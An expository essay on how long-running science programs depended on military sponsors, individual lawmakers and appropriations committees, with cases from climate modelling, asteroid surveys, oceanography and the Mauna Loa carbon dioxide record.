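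The Weather Bureau and the armed forces set up a joint forecasting unit, which began issuing computer forecasts in May 1955. The forecasts took more than ten years to become reliably better than the judgment of experienced forecasters. The sponsors kept paying, perhaps because even a small improvement would be valuable to them and they could check progress every day.

A climate modeler fixes the conditions that determine average weather, such as sunlight and the positions of oceans and mountains, and calculates the average they produce. A weather forecast, by contrast, starts with today's weather, and its errors grow until it is useless. Norman Phillips of Charney's group tried climate modeling in 1955 on a computer with five kilobytes of memory. His model had two layers of air on a grid of 17 by 16 cells. When he added heat to part of it, the model produced a plausible jet stream and a weather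 disturbance that developed realistically for as long as a month.

Von Neumann called a conference to publicize the result and raise government money. That same year, the Weather Bureau created a section under Joseph Smagorinsky to model the whole atmosphere. Smagorinsky hired Syukuro Manabe from Tokyo and gave him a large programming staff. By 1965 their group had a nine-level model that included the effect of carbon dioxide on radiation. Manabe and his colleagues were later among the first to use such a model to calculate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, which Arrhenius had calculated by hand in 1896.

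Smagorinsky's section became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, moved to Princeton in 1968 and is now part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, approved a similar project there because he was interested in changing the weather. The physicist Cecil Leith had a working model by 1961, but he worked mostly alone, and the project ended in the mid-1960s when he became more interested in turbulence. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Yale Mintz sometimes struggled to get computer time, but his former students and visitors took his group's model to other institutions, including the RAND Corporation, where the Defense Department paid for studies with it.

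Modelers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which Congress established in 1960, had the most secure arrangement. Their work had its own budget line from the beginning, so they could run expensive climate calculations without having to justify each one, whereas the Livermore project had only a sympathetic director and one interested physicist. Von Neumann's idea of a weather weapon had helped raise the first grants, but the programs that lasted had permanent staff and an assignment to model the atmosphere.

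### Satellite trackers that found asteroids

From the ground, both satellites and asteroids look like faint points that move against the stars. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Air Force ran a network of telescopes called GEODSS, with mirrors about one meter wide, to track satellites far from Earth. It also paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop a better electronic camera for these telescopes. Photographic film records only about 1% of the sunlight an asteroid reflects into a telescope. The new camera recorded about 65% and could take the next picture almost immediately.

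In the 1980s, a university team called Spacewatch used electronic detectors to find asteroids, but the detectors' slow electronics limited how much sky the team could cover. In 1995 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Air Force started Near-Earth Asteroid Tracking (NEAT), which used a GEODSS telescope on Maui, Hawaii. NEAT took several short exposures of one patch of sky over an hour or two and then moved to the next. It could not detect objects as faint as Spacewatch could, but it covered more sky.

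That year a NASA working group argued for borrowing more Air Force equipment. *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, by Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, noted that the Air Force had six main GEODSS telescopes that it was not using for its regular satellite work. The Air Force estimated that one of these with the new camera could find Earth-crossing asteroids ten times as fast as all the world's searches combined. NASA's own program would cost $24 million over five years and find 90% of large objects by around 2011. Help from the Air Force and other countries might bring that forward to 2006. Astronomers got the Air Force's help and still took until the end of 2010, so the borrowed telescopes probably made up for equipment that NASA never bought.

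Lincoln Laboratory's own search, Lincoln Near-Earth Asteroid Research (LINEAR), started regular work in New Mexico in March 1998. *Detection and Discovery of Near-Earth Asteroids by the LINEAR Program* (Evans, Shelly and Stokes, 2003) reports that the telescope photographed each patch of sky five times at half-hour intervals. Software lined up the stars in the five images, removed the background and looked for points that moved. It flagged anything that moved in an unusual direction or faster than half a degree per day, about a twelfth of the Moon's width over the two hours. On a long winter night LINEAR detected 10,000 to 12,000 moving objects, nearly all harmless asteroids between Mars and Jupiter.

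LINEAR made 65% of the world's near-Earth asteroid discoveries in its first five years. The Spaceguard report had put the number of large ones at about 2,200, but estimates based mainly on LINEAR's data lowered this to 1,090, give or take 180. The goal of finding 90% of them therefore meant finding about 980 objects instead of 1,980.

LINEAR's share of discoveries fell as other surveys improved. Its best year was 2004, when it made 304 discoveries, and in 2010 it made 104. By September 2011 it had found 2,423 near-Earth objects, nearly 30% of all those known and more than 40% of the large ones, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *History of LINEAR*. The astronomers had borrowed the telescope design, the camera and years of Air Force development, but they had separate money to run the search, because NASA paid the operating costs from 1998.

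Before that, the team depended on a large camera that belonged to someone else. It was unavailable for most of 1997, so the team used an older one that covered only a fifth of the telescope's view.

| Period | Camera | Observations per month | New near-Earth objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 1997 | Old | 6,014 | 4 |
| October 1997 | New | 52,575 | 9 |
| November 1997 to January 1998 | Both | 10,401 | 5 |
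| March 1998 | New | 151,035 | 13 |

In 2014 LINEAR moved to a much larger instrument, the Space Surveillance Telescope, with a 3.5-meter mirror. Lincoln Laboratory had built it for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to track satellites and debris. By 2015 the asteroid searchers had it for about eight nights a month, while the Catalina Sky Survey was observing 24 nights a month with its own telescopes. In October 2016 DARPA handed the telescope to the Air Force, and it went to Western Australia to cover the southern sky. The asteroid searchers lost one of the best instruments they had ever used, for reasons unrelated to asteroids. The telescope did not start operating again until 2022, as Landis and colleagues recount.

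Civilian owners of equipment can be just as hard to rely on. In the 1990s astronomers measured asteroids by radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico and Goldstone in California. Arecibo was used mainly for radio astronomy and atmospheric research, and Goldstone for communicating with spacecraft. Radar can fix an asteroid's orbit far more precisely than an optical telescope can. But radar astronomy of all kinds got less than 5% of the time at each site, and a good opportunity to observe a new asteroid rarely lasts more than a week or two. Shoemaker and colleagues expected to miss roughly 90% of the opportunities at Arecibo. They still advised against building a dedicated radar, which would have cost more than $100 million.

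### Fireballs in missile-warning data

The military also had data that asteroid researchers wanted. American warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and other sensors in orbit detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. An asteroid a few meters wide makes a similar flash when it breaks up in the atmosphere. These sensors cover most of the planet day and night, including the oceans, so they record impacts by objects too small for telescope surveys to have found in advance.

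Scientists can work out the size of an object from its flash. They add up the light over time and divide by the estimated share of the object's energy that came out as light. This gives its total energy of motion, ½mv², so if they know the speed v, they can solve for the mass m. The result depends heavily on the estimated share. A rock two meters wide, with a density of three tons per cubic meter, has a mass of about 12.6 tons. At 20 kilometers per second, it carries about as much energy as 600 tons of TNT.

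In 1995 Shoemaker and colleagues reported that military sensors in space had already detected such impacts, and that the Air Force was considering whether to share its sensors for planetary defense. For years the military released data on only selected events, and in 2009 it stopped releasing any. NASA and the Air Force signed an agreement in 2013, after which CNEOS began publishing a list of fireballs with their times, locations and energies. In 2022 the Space Force, which had taken over this work from the Air Force, released records of how the brightness of almost a thousand fireballs changed over time.

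The public list still omits margins of error for position and speed, because these could help an adversary judge how well the satellites work. Without them, researchers who trace a fireball back to its original orbit can't easily tell how accurate the result is. Releasing the data was a small burden on the military compared with lending a telescope, but a regular public list didn't appear until 18 years after the Air Force's review.

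### Secrecy and lost support

Secrecy affected oceanographers in a similar way. The Navy classified detailed measurements of the ocean's depth, which submarine crews needed for navigation. When Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen mapped the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s, they published a drawing of the terrain because they could not publish a map with exact depths. The drawing still showed the rift along the middle of the ocean, which later became important evidence that the continents move. Some scientists tried to keep their work in the open. Arnold recalled that he was happy to take Army money as long as nobody made him get a top-secret clearance.

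Climate researchers came closer to losing their funding altogether. Military officers became less interested in basic science, and in the 1960s Congress pushed the armed services toward research with a more immediate military use. The National Science Foundation took over much of the support for basic climate research. It had the money because the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had frightened Congress into raising the foundation's budget more than tenfold by 1959. Federal money for meteorology also grew sixfold between 1958 and 1967, after adjusting for inflation. Climate scientists had not arranged to have this new sponsor available.

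Funding then stopped growing and barely kept up with inflation for two decades. Routine measurements were especially vulnerable. When Congress cut spending in the early 1960s, the Weather Bureau had to drop research not directly related to forecasting, which nearly ended the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa. Even NOAA, a civilian agency that funded much climate research from its founding in 1970, designed its weather instruments mainly for daily forecasts, and they were poorly suited to tracking slow changes over decades.

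Hart (1992), in *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, identifies three ways that leading atmospheric scientists deliberately sought sponsors between 1957 and 1974. They tried to build independent institutions where they could set their own priorities. They took sides in disputes between agencies over who should control research on changing the weather, hoping to gain allies. Later they adopted the language of the environmental movement to interest a different set of agencies. Hart judges that none of these was "particularly successful".

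Hart's verdict seems too harsh on the independent institutions. The National Center for Atmospheric Research gave climate modelers a secure place to work, and they kept it after public interest in weather control faded. But climate models took years to become important in politics, so the benefit would have been hard to see in 1974. The verdict fits the other two methods better, because an alliance over weather control could last only as long as agencies wanted to control the weather, and money for the environment leveled off in the later 1970s.

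### The dispute over Navy money

A sponsor can also change what scientists study. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that Navy money enabled and constrained American oceanography, leaving "domains of ignorance" as well as knowledge. The Navy needed to know about the seafloor and the water its submarines moved through, and oceanographers made great advances on both, including on deep-ocean circulation and the movement of the plates that make up Earth's crust.

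They learned much less about life in the sea. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed studying giant squid with Alvin, a research submarine that the Navy had funded. Sea life was not a priority for the Navy, the main funder, and scientists got their first look at these animals in the deep much later than they might have, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. The delay was a minor loss compared with the progress on plate tectonics, but it shows how research on a topic can fall behind without anyone forbidding it.

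Reviewers have largely accepted that the Navy influenced the content of the science. Watkins and Ohnesorge, reviewing Naomi Oreskes's book *Science on a Mission* for philosophers of science under the same title, call her case "compelling and careful". *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the book's first story as one of a "fruitful partnership" between oceanographers and the Navy. It is harder to determine what would have happened without that partnership.

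The American Institute of Physics gives the main reply to Oreskes's criticism, which is that without Cold War money, research in many areas would have advanced "far more sluggishly or not at all". Before the Second World War, Scripps had about a dozen researchers and one ship, and it lost much of its private income in the Depression. An institution that size probably could not have studied squid or carbon dioxide on a large scale.

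This reply is more convincing for some research than for others. Only a government was likely to build bases in Antarctica or pay for the first computer forecasts. The first group to issue such forecasts routinely, in Sweden in December 1954, also worked for an air force. Radiocarbon dating is a weaker example, since a university and a foundation paid for most of the early work and the Air Force contract probably only sped it up. The American Institute of Physics estimates that about half the support for American research outside the military had some indirect link to military demands. The other half came from universities, foundations and companies.

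Oreskes and her critics also compare Navy funding with different alternatives. It looks generous if oceanographers would otherwise have had no money, but restrictive if a civilian funder could have given them as much and let them choose their own questions. The United States had no such funder in the 1940s and early 1950s. The National Science Foundation came closest, but it didn't have enough money to take over until after Sputnik, when Congress raised its budget largely because of the same rivalry with the Soviet Union.

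## Dependence on individual lawmakers

Unlike the Navy, which helped climate scientists without caring about climate change, a few lawmakers cared about distant dangers and worked on them for years. A legislative champion is a lawmaker who repeatedly devotes time and influence to one program, for example by holding hearings, writing bills and asking officials why they have done so little.

Congress also supports programs for reasons that outlast any one member. A mandate stays in law after its author leaves, and a local economic interest passes to whoever wins the seat next. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland senator and the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, retired in January 2017, but spending on DART, which a Maryland laboratory runs, still rose steeply over the next two years. Asteroid defense has no voting constituency, meaning a group such as retirees whose votes lawmakers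 are afraid to lose. Most Americans tell pollsters they want asteroid defense, but few would vote against a candidate over it.

Most of what George Brown, Dana Rohrabacher, Al Gore and Hubert Humphrey had worked for continued after each of them died, lost an election or moved on. But a program that depends on one lawmaker is in trouble when that person leaves.

### Brown and Rohrabacher on asteroids

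Astronomers warned lawmakers directly about the danger from asteroids. David Morrison briefed a group of members of Congress interested in space in 1989, the year before Congress asked NASA for its first study. Brown, a California Democrat, became chairman of the House science committee in 1991 and still held the post when the committee asked NASA for a second plan in 1994. He lost the chairmanship when Republicans won the House that November.

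Rohrabacher, a California Republican, took over the space subcommittee in 1997 and kept up the pressure. He and Brown disagreed sharply about other science. In 1995 Rohrabacher had held hearings that questioned the evidence for global warming, and Brown published a rebuttal. Neither man represented Arizona, New Mexico or Hawaii, where the main asteroid surveys operated.

Rohrabacher held a hearing on asteroids on May 21, 1998, two weeks after the release of *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet hitting Earth. According to *Asteroids*, a NASA memo on the hearing (Cherry, 1998), Rohrabacher praised Brown's long record on the subject and criticized NASA for spending less than its own advisers had recommended. Clark Chapman testified that astronomers had found only about 245 of at least 2,000 large objects, and that finding 90% would take nearly a century at the current rate. Spacewatch, one of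 the main searches, got only about a quarter of its money from NASA and most of the rest from private donors.

Carl Pilcher, a NASA official, told the subcommittee that the agency was committed to finding 90% of the large objects within a decade. He said it had doubled the search budget to $3 million a year and would spend at least that much in future. The hearing itself can't have caused the increase, which NASA had already made, although officials may have expected the questions. It did get them to make a public promise. Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat, thought the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action, and said, "if it is money we need to know how much."

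Brown died in July 1999. Rohrabacher introduced a bill named after Brown in June 2004, but it never left the subcommittee. In March 2005 he introduced another bill with the same short title and purpose, and the full committee approved it by voice vote. The approval took little effort. According to the House Committee on Science's record, the chairman had added the bill to the agenda at the last minute, Rohrabacher submitted his speech in writing, and nobody proposed an amendment. The committee finished with this bill and three others in 67 minutes.

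Between the two attempts, astronomers found that Apophis would come very close to Earth. Rohrabacher cited the close approach in his statement, and the chairman mentioned the recent publicity about asteroids. The earlier bill may also have run out of time, since Rohrabacher introduced it only about six months before that Congress ended. Lawmakers put the new survey goal into a larger NASA law at the end of 2005.

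### Gore on climate and Humphrey on arms control

In the 1960s, Al Gore learned about rising carbon dioxide from Roger Revelle, who taught him at Harvard. Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, entered the House in 1977 and helped lead a hearing on the subject in 1981, with Revelle as a witness. The Reagan administration was then planning to cut the Energy Department's carbon dioxide research. Gore held more hearings over the next few years, and the research program survived, though it is hard to tell how much the hearings helped.

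Another lawmaker, Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado, organized the June 1988 hearing that made global warming national news. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, had told the Senate energy committee in November 1987 that the planet was warming, and few people noticed. He told the committee much the same thing at Wirth's hearing, during a heat wave and a severe drought, and newspapers put it on their front pages.

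Gore moved to the Senate in 1985 and became vice president in 1993, but he still couldn't win over Congress on climate policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. After Gore lost the 2000 presidential election, federal climate research continued to receive well over a billion dollars a year.

Hubert Humphrey, a Minnesota Democrat, became chair of a new Senate subcommittee on disarmament in 1955. He thought the government needed a permanent staff to study arms control and prepare for negotiations, but his 1960 bill to create a "National Peace Agency" failed. John F. Kennedy, who had supported a similar idea as a senator, won the presidency that year and sent Congress his own proposal in 1961. Humphrey sponsored it in the Senate, and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency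 that September.

Humphrey left the Senate to become vice president in 1965, returned in 1971 and died in January 1978. The agency lasted another 21 years.

### Whether the programs needed them

The asteroid search budget does not seem to have depended on Rohrabacher. It barely grew for five years after his bill became law. He lost his seat in November 2018, and the planetary defense budget roughly doubled that budget year. The search budget rose only slightly in the eight years after Brown died, so his death made no obvious difference either. Both men served on the science committee, which does not control appropriations.

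The claim that champions matter is more plausible for laws. Someone had to write the asteroid bill, and few other members were interested. But champions may succeed only when an event or a local interest makes it easy for their colleagues to agree. In several cases a lawmaker tried much the same thing twice, with different results.

| Lawmaker | Earlier attempt | Later attempt | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
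| Humphrey | 1960: his bill for a peace agency fails | 1961: Congress creates an arms control agency | Kennedy became president |
| Wirth | 1987: Hansen's testimony gets little attention | 1988: Hansen's testimony is front-page news | A heat wave and drought |
| Rohrabacher | 2004: his asteroid bill dies in subcommittee | 2005: a similar bill clears the committee | News about Apophis |

This suggests that circumstances mattered more than how hard the champion tried. The evidence is weak, though, because these cases are well known for the later attempt's success, and the earlier attempt may have helped it succeed. The events alone could not have produced these laws. The champion's most useful contribution was probably having a proposal ready when other lawmakers became willing to pass it.

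Even a dramatic event may not bring extra money. The Chelyabinsk explosion did not, although Rohrabacher was still in the House.

### Opponents

One determined opponent can matter as much as a determined supporter. A supporter has to help secure money every year, but an opponent may have to win only once, because restarting a closed program takes new staff and often a new law. NASA began a search for radio signals from other civilizations in October 1992. Less than a year later, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada ended its funding with a single amendment. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina led the campaign against the arms control agency that Humphrey had helped create.

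A lawmaker who champions one field can oppose another. At the 1998 hearing, Rohrabacher suggested paying for the asteroid search with money from Mission to Planet Earth, NASA's satellite program for studying Earth and its climate. Cutting that program's $1.4 billion budget by about 0.2% would have doubled the money for the search.

A program can also draw opposition because of who champions it. Gore had recently proposed a satellite to send back continuous pictures of the whole Earth, and Rohrabacher complained that NASA could find $50 million for it but not a few million for asteroids. Congress delayed the satellite, and NASA put it in storage in 2001. It launched in 2015, mainly to warn of solar storms.

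### Appropriations committees in 2026 and 2027

The House and Senate appropriations committees write the yearly spending bills. Their members have a strong interest in keeping control over federal spending, even if they don't care about asteroids or the oceans, and new members inherit that interest. A committee could therefore protect a program for longer than an individual lawmaker who champions it.

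In 2025, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% for the 2026 budget year. It also proposed closing NOAA's research office, cutting the National Science Foundation by 55% and ending funding for the observatory on Mauna Loa. Both appropriations committees rejected the NASA cuts that summer, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* (2026). In January 2026, the House and Senate passed a final bill that fully funded NASA and the National Science Foundation. NASA had not ended any active science mission by the end of 2025. The society gives its own campaign part of the credit, though the committees had their own reasons to resist the cuts.

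Congress finished appropriations more than three months into the budget year, after the agencies had already lost people. By July 2025, nearly 4,000 of NASA's roughly 18,000 employees had signed up to leave under the administration's resignation program. A later appropriation can pay for replacements but can't bring back employees who have taken other jobs.

The White House again proposed deep cuts for 2027. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Smith (2026), *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*.

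| | 2026 law | 2027 request | House committee | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of NASA | 24.4 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| NASA science | 7.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

The House committee kept NASA's total budget almost the same but moved $1.3 billion out of science. An appropriations committee can therefore protect an agency's total budget and still cut the part that studies a long-term danger. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that House appropriators also backed a 20% cut to the National Science Foundation, while the Senate draft would give it a modest increase. Gerard (2026) reported in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather* that the Senate draft for NOAA again rejects closing the research office and keeps its programs at about the same funding or slightly more.

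Congress had not finished these bills when the 2027 budget year began in October, but it had passed a stopgap law to fund the government until December 11, 2026. Kovac reported in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* that the law also paused a plan to give political appointees control over science grants.

Senate appropriators left out limits on "pocket rescissions", according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). A president who asks Congress to cancel money can withhold it for 45 days while lawmakers decide. If the request comes late enough in the budget year, the money expires before the 45 days end. The administration used this tactic on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025. It could also undo a science appropriation that both appropriations committees approved.

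### The ocean sensors

The Ocean Observatories Initiative is a network of more than 900 sensors that the National Science Foundation built for $386 million. It measures ocean circulation, marine life and climate change, and it was supposed to run for at least 25 years from 2016. *Trump Administration Backtracks On Removing Ocean Sensors* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that the foundation proposed cutting the network's funding by 80% for 2026 and that Congress refused. Even so, the foundation announced in May 2026 that it would remove nearly all the equipment from the water.

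Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, led the opposition. Merkley argued that the administration had no right to shut down a program that Congress had authorized and funded, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers fight to stop the Trump administration's dismantling of a $386M ocean* (2026). On June 17 the Senate passed their bill to stop the removal. The foundation backed down the next day, before the bill could become law.

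Local interests were strong here. Fishing crews and emergency services in Oregon use the data. Five of the ten senators who signed a letter of protest came from Oregon, Washington and Alaska, which have sensors off their coasts. Two more came from Massachusetts, where the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution helps run the network. But North Carolina's two Republican senators did not sign, even though the foundation planned to remove sensors off their coast too. The 2026 appropriation was not enough to keep the sensors in the water. Merkley and Murkowski also sit on the Senate Appropriations Committee, so the episode can't show whether champions or committees protect a program better.

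The rescue came after NSF had already removed the array of sensors off Oregon. The foundation's *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* acknowledged the removal and said NSF planned to put the array back after servicing. The equipment was still out of the water in late July, according to Alaska Native News' *Murkowski, Merkley Continue Oversight of Restoring NSF Ocean Monitoring Systems* (2026), a statement from Murkowski's office. The senators warned that budget uncertainty was making it hard to keep the staff needed to reinstall it. Even if the array is reinstalled, the measurements it missed cannot be recovered.

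## Keeping the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record unbroken

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa almost every day since March 1958. Their graph, the Keeling Curve, is probably the best-known evidence that people are changing the atmosphere. The record has gaps, and a shortage of money contributed to the first long one. For decades the work cost only $100,000 to $200,000 a year, but Charles David Keeling, who started it, and his son Ralph, who took over in 2005, spent much of their careers looking for that money.

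### A steady number

In the early 1950s, chemists' measurements of carbon dioxide in the air varied widely from place to place, with some Arctic readings below 200 parts per million (ppm) and some tropical readings above 350 ppm. A new network of 15 stations in Scandinavia produced equally scattered results. Its chemists, who measured the gas by absorbing it in a barium hydroxide solution, attributed the scatter to real differences between air masses.

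Keeling, then a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, used a slower and more exact method. He collected air in glass flasks, froze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen and measured its pressure with a column of mercury. Each sample took more than an hour. Around midday on sunny days, when the air mixes well, he kept getting about 315 ppm. In June 1955 he found 316.2 ppm in a Yosemite forest and 315.9 ppm over barren ground a few miles away. The Scandinavians' daytime averages were close to his, but their readings varied far more. In *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, Keeling concluded that earlier chemists had mistaken errors in their own methods for variation in the atmosphere.

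If the air had a steady background level of carbon dioxide, a few good stations might be enough to detect a worldwide rise. In early 1956 Keeling explained this to Harry Wexler, head of research at the Weather Bureau, in a 15-minute interview. Wexler decided to pay for continuous measurements on Mauna Loa with money from the International Geophysical Year, a program in which 67 countries studied the Earth in 1957 and 1958. Keeling wanted to use an infrared gas analyzer, an industrial instrument that measures how much infrared radiation a stream of air absorbs, though even its manufacturer did not claim it was accurate enough.

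### Surveys every ten years

Roger Revelle, who hired Keeling at Scripps, instead wanted large surveys of the air and ocean about once a decade. He expected the first to provide a baseline for comparison 10 or 20 years later. He told Keeling to get the ship and aircraft sampling ready first, and would not sign Keeling's travel orders for Hawaii. Wexler eventually sent another meteorologist to install the analyzer.

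On its first day, the Mauna Loa instrument measured 313 ppm of carbon dioxide, within 1 ppm of what Keeling had predicted. The level rose for two months, a power failure stopped the instrument for several weeks, and in July the reading was lower than in March. Keeling worried that the results would be hopelessly erratic, but the second year repeated the pattern almost exactly. The pattern came from northern plants, which take up carbon dioxide in summer and release it in winter.

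Surveys ten years apart could easily have confused this cycle with the long-term rise. The level was then rising by about 0.7 ppm a year, or 7 ppm in a decade, and the seasonal swing at Mauna Loa is around 6 ppm. A survey in spring followed by one in autumn ten years later would have missed most of the rise, and the reverse order would have made it look nearly twice as large. Surveying in the same month both times would have avoided this error, but in 1956 nobody knew there was a regular cycle.

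Occasional surveys also leave more room for doubt. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* asks readers to imagine the curve with only one point every decade or two. A skeptic could reasonably ask whether the later measurements were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. Hardly anyone who looks at the full curve would think to ask these questions. The program has an obvious interest in this argument, but scattered data did mislead scientists in the 1950s. Keeling later recalled that the older readings, reinforced by several years of Scandinavian ones, had seemed to show that nearly all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the air. The Mauna Loa record soon showed that this was wrong.

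### How many years a trend takes to show

Statisticians can estimate how long a monitoring program must run before it detects a trend. The standard formula comes from Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*:

n = [(3.3 σ / ω) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here n is the number of years of monthly data, and ω is the size of the trend per year. σ is the typical size of the noise, meaning the monthly ups and downs that remain after removing the trend and the seasonal cycle. φ measures how much one month's noise resembles the next month's. Each month is independent evidence if φ is zero, but if φ is high, an unusual month tends to be followed by several more, which can look like a trend.

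The formula comes from the uncertainty of the trend estimate, which with n years of data is σ/n^(3/2) multiplied by the square root above. Scientists usually accept a trend as real if it is more than twice its uncertainty. To have a 90% chance of passing that test, the true trend has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty. Solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose the trend is 0.7 ppm a year and φ is 0.5, so the square root is 1.73. If the noise is 0.35 ppm, a plausible value for clean mountain air, then n = (3.3 × 0.5 × 1.73)^(2/3), or about 2 years. If the noise is 14 ppm, as it might be with crude chemical measurements taken among farms and forests, then n = (3.3 × 20 × 1.73)^(2/3), or about 23.5 years. The noise levels and φ are illustrative assumptions.

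| Assumed noise | Years to detect a rise of 0.7 ppm a year | The same, with an unknown instrument shift halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 ppm | 2 | 3 |
| 3.5 ppm | 9 | 15 |
| 14 ppm | 23.5 | 37 |

Keeling had a rough estimate of the rise in carbon dioxide after two years. Doubling the length of a record cuts the uncertainty of the trend by a factor of almost three, and after four years he could tell that only about half the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the air. That settled the argument over whether the oceans were absorbing much of it.

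The last column covers cases where scientists replace an instrument without knowing how its readings compare with the old one's. They then have to estimate the size of the jump as well as the trend. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump halfway through a record adds roughly 50% to the time needed to detect the trend. Ignoring the jump is worse, because a jump of 1 ppm in the middle of a ten-year record would add a false trend of 0.15 ppm a year, about a fifth of the real rise in Keeling's first years.

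A few missing months therefore do little damage to the record if the new instrument's measurements match those of the old one. Scientists ensure this through calibration, regularly testing the analyzers on tanks of air with a known amount of carbon dioxide. This takes constant work by people who know the instruments, so a program that loses its staff for a year may lose more than a year of data.

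Keeling had a good site, a precise method and a gas that was rising steadily, but most environmental monitoring programs need decades to detect the change they are looking for. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting the expected trend in ultraviolet radiation at Mauna Loa would take 97 years.

### Funding crises from 1958 to 2013

Money from the International Geophysical Year ran low in November 1958, when the Mauna Loa record was eight months old. Hans Suess, the chemist who had found fossil carbon in recent wood, asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 set aside for Suess's own carbon-14 research. Suess could apply to the Atomic Energy Commission to fund that research instead. According to the American Institute of Physics, funding agencies then trusted scientists to spend grants as they thought best. Keeling later won money from the National Science Foundation, whose budget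 was growing after Sputnik.

The foundation's help mattered again when Congress cut science spending a few years later. The carbon dioxide program needed about $100,000 a year. Keeling had to stop continuous measurements at the South Pole at the end of 1963, and managers told the Mauna Loa staff that the observatory would probably close. In the spring of 1964, the Mauna Loa record stopped for several months. Kalau (2026), in *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*, quotes Scripps as blaming budget cuts, while the American Institute of Physics says the analyzer broke down. Both are probably right, since Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician. He and his allies managed to get just enough money from the foundation to continue.

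By 1964 Keeling had about six years of data to show what the country would lose. In November 1958 he had only a few months of puzzling data, and he probably could not have persuaded a stranger to pay for more. Suess's $10,000 may have been the most important money the program ever received. Keeling thought the Scandinavians would have fixed their methods within a year or two but had too little money for a remote station, so the world might have waited many years for comparable data.

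In 1965 a presidential science panel endorsed monitoring carbon dioxide for decades, which secured the bare minimum of funding for a few years. By 1970 severe cuts threatened the program again. This time the environmental movement helped, and officials put carbon dioxide into a new budget category for monitoring climate. Funding for the work doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. NOAA took over the observatory in 1973 and paid for it from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification". That budget belonged to a unit descended from one that had tracked radioactive fallout.

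In the late 1970s Keeling also gained the support of David Slade, a manager at the new Energy Department who wanted to spend $20 million to $30 million a year on greenhouse research, including about $200,000 for a global carbon dioxide network. But in 1978 Congress made NOAA responsible for the national climate program, and officials at NOAA and the National Science Foundation were trying to move all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. The foundation decided to stop paying for Keeling's routine measurements. At the start of 1981 he seemed to have run out of sponsors, until the director of Scripps appealed personally to Slade's boss, Edward Frieman, who agreed to provide the money.

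Within months the incoming Reagan administration announced that it would end this funding, and both Slade and Frieman lost their jobs. After Al Gore's hearing and a year of awkward press coverage, the administration kept the carbon dioxide monitoring but dropped the rest of Slade's program. The Energy Department then tried to hand the monitoring to NOAA, which was short of money too. The two agencies agreed that NOAA would administer some of the work while the Energy Department paid. Keeling later began getting occasional National Science Foundation grants again, and in 1982 he received an unexpected grant from the electric power industry's research institute.

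The Scripps program nearly ended again in 2013, eight years after Keeling's death. Ralph Keeling asked the public for money on Twitter and raised enough to pay salaries until the publicity brought in other funding. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) lists the program's funders since the 1950s, including the oil company BP and, more recently, Schmidt Sciences, a charity that former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded.

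The program survived partly because it was cheap: one colleague's spare grant or a few weeks of donations could keep it going. But its small cost also meant it was never important to any agency's budget. Energy Department managers spent months trying to pass on a cost of barely $200,000, although the department spent billions of dollars a year on research.

### Why funders disliked routine monitoring

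Keeling usually got good reviews from other scientists, but he had trouble with agency officials. The National Science Foundation existed to support new discoveries, and its officials told him they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. One reviewer who grudgingly backed a proposal in 1979 compared carbon dioxide monitoring to motherhood and said it seemed "even more expensive". Officials once asked Keeling to separate his basic research from his routine monitoring so that another agency could pay for the monitoring, but he did not reply.

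The foundation had a reasonable point, since it has to choose among thousands of proposals and a project that never ends takes money from new ones every year. But the officials' solution was strange. According to Morgan and Keeling, one program manager required two discoveries a year from the record to continue its funding.

The Mauna Loa record produced discoveries, but not on a schedule. In 1975 three scientists examined fifteen years of the data and found no significant change in the strength of the seasonal cycle. In 1996 Keeling and his colleagues reported that the growing season in the Northern Hemisphere had lengthened, which they could detect because the record was by then almost forty years long. A funder who had stopped the measurements in 1975 for lack of new results would have prevented that finding.

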